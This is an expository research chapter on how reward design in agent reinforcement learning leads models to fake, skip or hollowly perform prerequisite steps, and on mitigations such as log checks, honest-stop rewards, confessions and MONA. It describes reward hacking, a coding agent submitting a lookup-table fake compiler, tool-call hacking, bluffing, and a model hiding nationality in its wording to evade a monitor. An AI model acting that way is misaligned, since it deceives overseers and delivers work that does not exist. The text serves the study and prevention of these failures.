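Ma and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on the standard test, averaged over three training runs. The middle column is for training that adds the final progress to each rollout's reward without crediting it to particular turns.

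| Model size | Outcome only (GRPO) | With final progress | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9B | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35B | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

Most of the gain came from crediting progress to the turn where it happened. The advantage over the best outcome-only method shrank from 4.1 points with the 4B model to 0.2 points with the 35B model.

AppWorld tasks mix dependent and independent steps. In the alarm example, the agent needs the list before it can change anything, but the three changes don't depend on each other. The results don't show how much of the gain came from each kind of step. A test of discounting suggests credit for early steps matters. When Ma and colleagues reduced the credit a turn received for later progress, the agents took fewer turns and failed more of the hard tasks.

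## How rewards teach a model to fake or skip a prerequisite

A model that can't meet a prerequisite can stop and report the problem, or it can try to earn the reward without meeting it. It might skip the step by answering from memory instead of searching, call a search tool and ignore the results, or invent the result, as agent B did with the sales file. In several experiments on unsupported claims, skipped searches and pointless tool calls, researchers changed the reward and the model's behaviour changed with it. The evidence on invented results in long tasks comes mostly from observing models that had already been trained.

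### When faking pays

Let V be the reward for a rollout whose fake goes unnoticed, q the probability that the grader detects the fake, F the penalty for detection and S the reward for an honest stop. On average, faking earns more than stopping when

(1 − q)V − qF > S

F is 0 if B loses its whole reward when caught but gets no further penalty, and negative if B keeps part of the reward. Under independent credit, for example, B still earns 3/4 for its later steps, so F is −3/4.

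The table applies this to B with a download check that catches nine in ten fakes. The checks on the later steps still test only form.

| Reward rule | Fake undetected | Fake detected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Independent partial credit | 1 | 3/4 | 0.78 |
| Gated credit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Attenuated credit | 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Follow-through credit | 1 | 3/4 | 0.78 |

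An honest stop earns 0 under all five rules, and faking earns a higher reward under each of them. If the check were perfect, B would earn the same as A under all-or-nothing and gated credit, but not under the other three rules.

All-or-nothing and gated credit differ when B's later work is poor. If the invented file passes and B then does the forecast badly, gated credit gives 1/2 for the download and the cleaning, while all-or-nothing credit gives nothing. All-or-nothing credit rewards a fake only if the agent goes on to produce an acceptable report, but then it gives full credit. q also tends to be lower with all-or-nothing credit, because many developers who use it check only the finished product. If the download is never checked, q is 0 and B gets 1 every time.

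The value of q depends on what the grader reads. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent's logged summary can differ from what the agent actually ran, so a reward based on the summary can credit work that never happened. The value of q can also fall during training. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, describes experiments that used its automatic verifier as the reward. The agent learned to submit text that confused the language model judge into accepting wrong work. An extra check on the style of the output stopped this.

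Most of the rewards described so far set S to 0. The training data in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an exception, because a judge can accept a response that reports a tool failure and reject one that gives a made-up answer.

The inequality compares faking with giving up, but an agent can also keep looking for the real file. If it finds one with probability p and stops honestly otherwise, it earns p + (1 − p)S on average. With S = 0, looking earns more than faking when p is above 10% under gated credit, or above 78% under independent credit. An agent can earn more than with either strategy by looking first and inventing a file only if the search fails. Such an agent behaves well whenever the task is possible, so its success rate on ordinary tasks doesn't show what it does on impossible ones.

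### How an occasional invention becomes a habit

Suppose the sales file doesn't exist, the reward is all-or-nothing, and the model invents a file in 2% of rollouts. About 15% of groups of eight rollouts then contain at least one invented file. If only one rollout in a group invents a file and it passes the check, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each rollout that honestly stops gets −0.38, just as if the invented file were a real success. If it fails the check, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the group has no effect on the model.

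The model therefore loses nothing when the grader catches a fake. A check that catches 90% of fakes cuts the share of groups that reward one from 15% to 1.6%, so the model learns to fake about ten times more slowly. It still learns to fake, because no group on this task trains it not to. Reversing that would take a penalty for detected fakes or some reward for stopping.

Learning also speeds up as inventions become more common. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average push that a group gives towards one of two behaviours when the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It is proportional to

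h(1 − h) × (difference in average reward)

where h is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour. At h = 2%, the first part is about 0.02. At 20% it is 0.16, so the same difference in reward pushes eight times as hard.

Many models would start with an invention rate above 2%. Guo and colleagues measured an average rate of 45% when documents were missing. At that rate, 99% of groups of eight rollouts would include at least one with an invention and one without, so GRPO could reinforce invention from the first step.

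A small number of bad examples may be enough to start the process. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which cheating in 1% of the examples a model imitated before reinforcement learning led to severe cheating during reinforcement learning. It also cites a benchmark of tool-using agents on which the rate of exploits rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning.

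### An experiment that varied the reward for bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a simpler version of the choice between faking and trying. In one task, the model must say whether a short Python function is correct. If it says the function is buggy, it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this. If it says the function is correct, it earns a reward b without any check.

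On a buggy function, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for the bug earns a larger reward r, but only when the model's example works, which happens with probability p. In the sales task, the bluff corresponds to inventing the file, with b as its average reward, (1 − q)V − qF, and looking for the bug corresponds to looking for the real file. Bluffing should take over when b is greater than pr, or equivalently when the ratio pr/b is below 1.

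They ran the same test on logic puzzles, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model could earn b by saying, without proof, that the statement follows. To earn r, it had to say that the statement doesn't follow and list everything that does, and a program checked the list. In a third task, the model could answer a grade-school math problem or earn a guaranteed reward by saying "I don't know".

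Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning and then trained small open models at ratios on both sides of 1. They counted a run as collapsed if the final model gave the honest verdict at most 20% of the time, and as surviving if it did so at least 60% of the time. For the mathematics problems, collapse means the model stops trying to answer. The table leaves out two other sets of runs, which started from logic models with extra training.

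| Task | p before training | Highest ratio at which every run collapsed | Lowest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics or "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Several of these limits rest on a single run, and the gap between them is wide for code, but comparing pr with b predicts the outcome well. The mathematics result also shows that the sure reward can be too large. When it was worth more than trying, the models claimed not to know how to solve problems they could often solve.

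Some runs survived at ratios slightly below 1 because the model got better at the task. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, the share of honest attempts first fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1, and the honest share recovered to between 68% and 85%. At 0.93, one of two runs survived. If honest attempts become too rare before the model has improved, training has none left to reinforce and the collapse is permanent.

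To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery. It rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same rate as the untrained model's attempts would have passed the check. The expected rewards at the start were therefore the same, but the model gained nothing by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the models with a real check survived and two ended in between. All nine models with the lottery collapsed. An honest model can still collapse when the grader gives the right average reward but doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

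### Spillover from tasks that can be finished

Training on functions that really are correct can also encourage bluffing. On those functions, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to call buggy functions correct too. Bottman and Oblomkov find that a training step makes the model more honest only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the problems on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the spillover. On code, honesty rises from the start only if the plain ratio pr/b is at least about 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. The spillover shrinks as the model's answers on the correct functions stop varying.

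When the correct functions were removed from the training data, the drop disappeared. After ten steps, the model recognised 92% of buggy functions, compared with 26% when the training data included both kinds. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct function buggy, though it had accepted 80% of them before training. Very large rewards for finding bugs had a similar but milder effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct functions at the end of training.

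The sales task could produce the same spillover. If the file exists in most training tasks, the model earns most of its rewards for finishing reports, which may make it more likely to finish one even when the file is missing. Training only on tasks where the file is missing might instead teach it to report the file missing even when it exists.

The collapsed models could still distinguish statements that followed from the facts from those that didn't. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to predict from the logic model's internal activations whether a statement followed. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But the scores had shifted, so it now classified most statements that didn't follow as following, matching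 the models' answers.

These experiments cover single verdicts, so they don't show what happens when a model can bluff on one step and then earn rewards on three more that depend on it. They also assume that an honest attempt can succeed. If the sales file doesn't exist, p is 0, and a reward of any size for finding it won't make the search worthwhile.

Two studies changed the reward for later steps after an earlier step failed. Liu and colleagues compared gated with independent credit for sub-answers in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues trained agents with different strengths of attenuation. Both studies mainly report success rates, which don't measure whether a model became more or less likely to invent a missing result. A direct test would train the same model on chains whose first step sometimes can't succeed, vary only the reward for the later steps, and count how often the model invents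 the missing result.

### Skipping the step

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess from memory earns as much as an answer based on a search, so a model can skip a step without deceiving the grader.

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, tested how three versions of a reward affected a model's use of search. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions and told it to search Wikipedia exactly once before answering. The first version rewarded only the final response, with up to 1.5 for a correct answer and up to 0.4 for formatting. The other two also gave 0.2 for a search that ran without an error and 0.5 if the results contained the answer. One of these added the search rewards to the rollout's total, and the other credited them to the turn in which the model searched.

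| Training reward | Searches that ran successfully | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 28% | 4.7% |
| Final response only | 0% | 0% |
| Search rewards added to the total | 100% | 33.5% |
| Search rewards credited to the search turn | 100% | 50.1% |

The model gradually stopped searching when it was rewarded only for the final response, but it searched every time with either kind of search reward. This is good evidence that rewarding a prerequisite can keep a model from dropping it.

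By the end, the model got no answers exactly right and usually got the format wrong too, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned to do well from memory. Elsewhere in the paper, Zeng and colleagues report that the baselines got 20–30% of answers correct, which doesn't match these results. Searching may have declined because the untrained model managed a working search only 28% of the time. If failed searches often led to a wrong or badly formatted answer, the outcome reward would have discouraged searching before the model learned to do it well.

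The search rewards also give the model some reason to skip the search. Leaving formatting rewards aside, a correct answer from memory earns 1.5, while a useful search followed by a wrong answer earns 0.7. Searching and then answering correctly earns 2.2, so the model gains by skipping only if searching makes a correct answer less likely.

Verma had the opposite problem with a search agent whose only reward was the overlap between its answer and the correct one. The agent made far more searches than it needed, many of them nearly identical, without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. As in the previous case, the reward covered only the final response and gave no direct signal about how much to search.

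Accuracy alone can hide a skipped search. Verma points out that an agent that guesses can have the same accuracy as one that reads its sources, until the questions go beyond what the guessing agent has memorised. Chen and colleagues found such skipping by inspecting rollouts, in which an outcome-trained agent had answered 31% of questions without searching.

### Going through the motions

Rewarding the search stops the model from skipping it, but the model can earn that reward and then ignore the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking. They define it as earning a high reward for well-formed tool calls and correct answers without relying on what the tools return in the reasoning.

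DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, was retrained with a wider choice of tools. The reward was a weighted average of two scores, one for correct formatting and one for a correct answer. After training, 94.6% of its tool calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which opens the pages a search finds. Its answers were also worse than the original agent's on five of seven sets of general-knowledge questions.

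An agent that prefers one tool may still be using the results, since a short search extract often contains the answer. To test this, Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced the text of some tool results with the single word "content". The agent often continued as if it had found what it was looking for, and planned its next check on that basis. This is a sensible test for empty tool calls, because a model that uses its sources has to react when they disappear. However, the researchers print only one example and don't report how often the agent failed to react.

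They trained another agent to judge and cite each tool result, and it identified the placeholder as useless. But the reward wasn't the only difference in its training, because the agent had first imitated examples written by GPT-5 in the new format. The comparison shows that training can change the behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Sun and colleagues give clearer evidence of the reward's effect, because their software-repair model stopped repeating its search command once rewards for tool calls depended on the outcome. Repeating a valid command is an extreme case of faking a step, because the call works but contributes nothing.

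Developers can also try to reward a model for using its sources. Verma's search agent, whose accuracy fell while its total reward held steady, earned reward for overlap between the words of its answer and the passages it retrieved. After 1,000 training steps, it scored about 88% on this measure of grounding while making about one search per question. An agent can copy words from a passage without finding the fact that answers the question, so it can get a high grounding score and still answer incorrectly.

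Training then broke down at step 1,302. Verma suspected the response length limit and doubled it, but training broke down again at step 1,416. Making the extra rewards depend on a correct answer fixed the problem. This changed how the reward components were combined but kept the components the same.

### Step rewards for unfinished work

The same book reports a weaker case from software repair. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, which required fixing real bugs by typing commands. When the only reward was for passing the tests, training collapsed within about 30 steps. Verma then added partial rewards based on the number of commands, the amount of output and whether the model had changed any code. These kept training stable to step 146, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model didn't learn to fix more bugs.

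Verma concludes that the model followed the partial rewards and learned to look busy, but the figures only partly support this. The run shows that rewards for activity can keep training going without teaching the task. It isn't good evidence that the model learned to exploit those rewards, because it didn't get better at collecting them. The average reward was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at step 146.

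Verma also describes a web agent that fills in forms. If each completed field earns a reward, the agent may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Verma gives no training results for this example, but the robots in Yin and colleagues' experiments did something similar when they collected rewards for subtasks and then waited for time to run out.

To reward real progress rather than activity, the check must examine the state of the task instead of the agent's actions. In a form, for example, the agent can click on a field repeatedly, but it can change the field to the customer's correct address only once. If the sales task rewarded every command that runs without an error, it would reward B for creating its invented file, since writing a file is a valid command.

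### Invented results and missing foundations in long tasks

Most evidence on invented results comes from tests of already trained models, such as those by Guo and colleagues and in *DecepEval*. *DecepEval* varied the incentive only in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a training reward.

*SpecBench* tests models on much longer work. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see a set of tests, each covering one feature, and could revise their code repeatedly to pass them. Hidden tests then combined those features without adding any requirements beyond the instructions.

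The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but often scored far lower on the hidden tests. For agents using Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gaps also grew with task size. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th percentile of the gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

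In the most extreme case, an agent was supposed to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It submitted a program that compiled nothing and looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup program over the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

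This experiment involved no training, but selecting by score was enough to discard real work in favour of a fake. Reinforcement learning also selects behaviour by score, and it changes the model's parameters, so a fake that scores well once becomes more likely in later attempts.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but they also report that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built the features separately and left out the common structure they needed. In one database program, grouping and joining two tables each worked alone, but a query that used both failed because the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had produced. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

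This looks more like a skipped prerequisite than a lie. The features can't be combined without a shared record of tables and columns, but no visible test required one. Testing each feature separately has the same weakness as independent partial credit, because an agent can get full marks for the parts without building what connects them. Some of the difference may also be ordinary error, because the hidden tests are harder.

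More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases grew as the agents kept revising. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding visible tests that combined features. On the database task, the difference between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could build the missing structure once a test required it. On the compiler task, the difference rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests with conflicting requirements for closely connected code. On several other tasks, the extra tests had almost no effect, perhaps because the agents couldn't make the features work together.

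## Checking prerequisites and rewarding an honest stop

The expected reward for faking a prerequisite depends on q, the chance that the grader detects the fake, and on the rewards for detected and undetected fakes. An agent gains by faking when this expected reward exceeds the reward for an honest stop. A developer can therefore discourage faking by improving the checks, penalizing detected fakes or rewarding honest stops. The developer can also keep rewards for later steps from reinforcing the step where the agent faked the prerequisite.

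### Checking the environment instead of the agent's account

An agent can write "I downloaded the file" even if it didn't. A check is harder to fool if it ignores such claims and examines the current state of the environment or a log of what happened there.

In the sales task, a state check opens the folder and compares the file with the true figures, which the developer must already have. A log check doesn't need these figures. The web server in the training environment can record a fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each file it sends. If the fingerprint of the file in the folder isn't in the log, the file didn't come from that server. Agent B's invented file would fail this check however realistic it looked. Agent C's genuine copy from elsewhere would also fail, unless the environment logs every download. But B could then pass by uploading its invented file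 to a public website and downloading it again, so the developer also needs a list of trusted sources.

As long as a detected fake earns the same 0 as an honest stop, better detection only slows the spread of faking. An agent with enough access can also attack the check. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and exploiting logs among the ways agents earn undeserved rewards. A separate program should therefore write the log, in a place the agent can't change.

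An agent can still cheat a protected log if it controls what reaches it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera records a box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box, then pushes both into the hole and earns the box reward twice. Ending the episode whenever something blocks the camera would remove the advantage of blocking it. Likewise, a missing log entry for the sales file should count as a failed download, although a logging fault would then penalise honest agents too.

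### Values the agent can't guess

A developer can also make later steps depend on information that only the real prerequisite supplies. SCOPE-RL did this in mathematics by hiding the correct sub-answers from the model. In the sales task, the environment could generate new sales figures for every rollout and require the report to state the exact total for March. If the total could be any whole number from 100,000 to 999,999, a blind guess would have a 1 in 900,000 chance of being right. B would then fail the final check even if the download check accepted its file.

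The figures have to change between rollouts because a model that attempts the same task many times can memorise its answers. New inputs would also have caused the lookup program that one agent submitted as a compiler in *SpecBench* to fail.

The value that the check requires also matters. A password at the top of the sales file would prove only that the agent opened the file. The agent could copy the password and still invent a forecast if the real data were difficult to clean. A total that the agent can calculate only from correctly cleaned data tests more of the work. Such a value is easy to find for a forecast but harder to find for a written analysis, because two good analyses may share no exact value.

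Such a value doesn't help the trainer distinguish A from B when the file is missing, because both earn 0. It also gives no protection if the agent can read the grader's copy of the answer.

### Evidence that the agent used a result

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues tried to stop search agents from ignoring the results of their tool calls. The environment attaches an identifier to every search result. After each tool call, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the ones it will use. The reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

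The first part checks the citations. A step scores +1 if the agent gives its verdict in the right format, cites something if the verdict is "helpful" and nothing otherwise, and cites only identifiers that the tool returned. Otherwise the step scores −1. An agent can pass by citing any result the tool returned, so passing doesn't show that the agent read the result.

The second part tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The trainer picks one correctly cited step, changes the text of the results and measures how the probability of the verdict "helpful" changes:

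- If the agent said "helpful", the trainer replaces the cited text with something irrelevant. The reward is the fall in the probability.
- If the agent said "not helpful", the trainer replaces one result with invented text that seems relevant. The reward is the rise in the probability.

The third part scores the answer. Early in training, the score depends mostly on whether GPT-4o-mini judges that the cited evidence supports the answer. As the model being trained becomes more accurate, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct.

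Suppose three agents all answer correctly late in training, when almost all the weight in the third part is on correctness. The first uses its search results, and its probability of saying "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the trainer replaces them. Its reward is (1 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.90. The second cites results but ignores their content, so its probability doesn't change and its reward is 0.67. The third answers from memory without searching, and its reward is 0.33 if the evidence test counts as 0 when there is nothing to test. A reward for correct answers alone would be the same for all three.

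But the evidence test applies only to the verdict, not to the reasoning or the answer, so an agent could learn to judge relevance accurately and still answer from memory. The invented text in the second case doesn't have to be true, so the reward encourages the agent to call a false but relevant document helpful. That is a reasonable way to test whether the agent reads its results, but it doesn't teach the agent to reject a fabricated source.

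The trained agent averages 67.4% accuracy across seven sets of general-knowledge questions, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher retrained with the same tools and an ordinary reward. A model that only imitated the examples in the new format averages 41.9%, so the examples alone don't explain the result. A closer test would be to train that model with the ordinary reward.

The agent also lost less accuracy when given an irrelevant tool. When Ma, Huang and colleagues added one for a set of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9% to 31.8%, while their agent's fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. Applying the evidence test to two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final score. These results are consistent with better use of evidence, but they measure accuracy, not how often an agent ignored what it found.

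### Checking intermediate work against records

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check an agent's intermediate work. For questions that require searching, a rule matches the agent's evidence to the retrieved text. For programming, the verifier tracks successive versions of the code and reruns the agent's own tests. For mathematics, it checks each numerical equality. If a rule applies but the record it needs is missing, the check fails.

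Each check contributes to the reward of the step that produced the work. The reward for step t is

w × (outcome, at the last step only) + (1 − w) × (weighted sum of the checks passed at step t)

The check weights for a rollout add up to at most 1. For the first 50 updates, w is 1, so only the outcome counts. After that, the trainer draws a random w between 0 and 1 for each group of rollouts.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The average covers five benchmarks in search, programming, mathematics and visual mathematics. HotpotQA is the search benchmark.

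| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Average | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 46.8 |
| Outcome only | 45.0 | 57.7 |
| Outcome and a language-model judge | 46.4 | 58.3 |
| Outcome and fixed checks | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The fixed checks also raised the larger Qwen3.5-9B's average from 51.4% to 53.7%. On HotpotQA, which comes with human-marked supporting facts, the 4B model scored 61.4% when rewarded for finding those facts as well as for the outcome. It scored 47.3%, barely better than with no training, when rewarded only for finding the facts. Rewarding evidence-finding therefore helped when added to the outcome reward, but worked poorly as a replacement for it.

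These gains are small, and the settings list a single random seed. The tasks allowed at most five steps. Xu, Pei and colleagues measured accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the checks reduced faking.

For such checks to stop agent B, the verifier needs to trace later work to its original source. If its rules traced the cleaned table and the forecast back to the file the server sent, B would fail every check. If they instead compared the table with the file B invented and recomputed the forecast from that table, B would pass and collect rewards at three later steps. Each step's score includes all the rewards that follow it, so in a group of just A and B, the step in which B invents the file would get an advantage of +0.71 and A's stop would get −0.71.

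### Paying for an honest stop

Even a very good check leaves A with nothing. Suppose an undetected fake earns 0.75 on average, a detected one earns 0 with no further penalty, and the developer pays 0.2 for an honest stop. Faking earns less than stopping only if

(1 − q) × 0.75 < 0.2, or q > 73%

The reward for stopping can also make the agent give up too easily. If the reward is 0.2 for stopping, 1 for a successful full attempt and 0 for a failed one, stopping has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 20%. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, models similarly learned to say "I don't know" to problems they could often solve.

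The danger is smaller if the agent can try first and stop afterwards. That earns more than 0.2 on average whenever the agent has any chance of finding the file. Giving up at once can earn more only if trying first might make the agent miss the reward for stopping, either because it runs out of turns or because it submits wrong work without realizing it.

Better detection allows a smaller reward for stopping. The reward has to be more than 0.375 when q is 50%, 0.075 when q is 90%, and 0.0075 when q is 99%. The chance of success below which the agent gives up falls by the same amount, so a developer should improve the check before raising the reward.

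A penalty for detected fakes can also replace part of the reward for stopping. At 50% detection and a stop reward of 0.2, a penalty above 0.35 gives faking a lower expected reward than stopping. The penalty doesn't reward giving up, but it falls on any agent whose genuine work the grader mistakes for a fake.

These thresholds come from comparing average rewards, and GRPO can change them. In a group with seven honest stops at 0.2 and one fake, the fake's advantage is +2.65 if it passes and −2.65 if the grader catches it, because it then scores below the stops. The sizes of the rewards cancel out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So while fakes are rare, training discourages them whenever the grader catches more than 50% of them, and a stop reward of 0.01 works as well as 0.2.

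The same effect can keep a model that has learned to stop from learning to attempt the task again. If seven rollouts stop and one makes an honest attempt, the attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails. Training then discourages attempts that succeed less than half the time, even if stopping earns only 0.01 and success earns 1. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, training favors attempts whenever their average reward is higher than the reward for stopping.

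A developer who builds the training tasks knows which ones are impossible and can reward stopping only on those. This reward can be as large as the one for finishing, since an honest report is the best possible result on an impossible task. An agent that stops without looking gets nothing on the tasks it could have finished. However, an agent that searches carefully but misses a file that exists also gets 0 for stopping, so faking a result again has the higher expected reward unless detection is perfect or carries a penalty. A smaller reward for truthfully stopping after a documented search would help, and the developer can check the log to confirm that the agent made the search it describes.

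Ordinary question answering has the same problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that the company's research on hallucinations (Kalai et al., 2025) found that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses c points and admitting ignorance earns S, guessing has the higher expected score only when its chance of being right is above (S + c)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 50%.

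### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also reward honesty without changing the reward for the task. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists what the answer should have done, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for accuracy and completeness. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer.

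*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why this could work even when the model can fool the grader. Suppose a programming model can solve a problem properly 10% of the time and trick the tests 50% of the time, so tricking the tests earns more on the task. If the model then denies the trick in its confession, the denial might also fool the grader 50% of the time. An honest admission may convince the grader more often, because the model can easily show how it tricked the tests, and admitting the trick would then earn a higher confession reward.

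One experiment tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to print the required word count after each sentence whether or not the count was correct. The grader became less accurate on failed answers as training went on. Yet the same grader also scored the confessions, and the share of failures that the model confessed rose to nearly 100%.

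In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the model failed to confess more than 4.4% of its violations. OpenAI found that most of the failures came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

In later tests with improved training, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved badly, it became more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. This change may come from greater thoroughness as well as greater honesty. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid a high score.

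Confessions don't reduce the reward for faking. Under independent credit, B would keep its 3/4 and earn an extra reward for admitting that it invented the file. A developer could use the admission to reject B's report after training. But if the trainer used it to reduce B's task reward, B would have an incentive to deny inventing the file. Confessions can therefore reveal fakes, but the developer still needs another way to stop training from rewarding them.

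### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, which is how B's three later passes can reinforce its failed download. Farquhar and colleagues cut this connection in a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because each action earns only

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

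The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what the action leads to. The overseer may be a person or another model. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

In the process-reward version of GRPO, B's invented download received +1.22 in total. Under a myopic version with the same normalised scores, it would receive only its own −1.22. A's honest stop would also receive −1.22, so the overseer would still have to approve of stopping. If the download check accepted the fake, B would be rewarded immediately and MONA wouldn't help.

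Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a task in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The model is rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they cover the whole problem, and then for writing a program that passes them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The result held across ten training runs with each method.

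This is close to faking a prerequisite. The tests are supposed to define the problem for the next step, but the model weakened them because that made the next reward easier to earn. MONA removed that incentive without improving the check on the tests.

In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its wording, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances. The monitor almost never objected to either model. But when the researchers changed only the nationality, only the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The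 MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result became that summary's approval. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its wording. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, which come from continuing a solution and checking the answer, also depend on outcomes, so they don't qualify as approval under MONA.

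The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. An office agent may fail to learn more ordinary steps. In ProCredit's alarm task, reading the list earns nothing by itself and gets its credit from the changes that follow. Under MONA, the agent learns to read the list only if the overseer approves of this.

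In the grid with the camera, the fully myopic agent didn't learn to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed to count rewards further ahead to solve the task well, but counting too far ahead brought the camera trick back. Some settings in between still gave good performance without the trick. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought closer monitoring was enough.

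### Contracts for projects with self-reported progress

Economists have studied a similar problem in research funding. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, analyse a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. The sponsor can verify the second, which completes the project, but only the researcher knows whether the first has happened. The researcher can also secretly divert the funding for private benefit, which slows progress.

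A single deadline works badly because, as it approaches, a researcher who hasn't made the first breakthrough has little chance of making both and starts diverting the money. The sponsor would like to dismiss such a researcher, but if reporting no progress means dismissal, the researcher will falsely report progress.

The best contract guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, when the sponsor asks about progress. A researcher who reports the first breakthrough gets a short, fixed period to finish. One who reports no progress goes on probation, during which the sponsor may end the project at random, at a constant rate, until the researcher reports a breakthrough.

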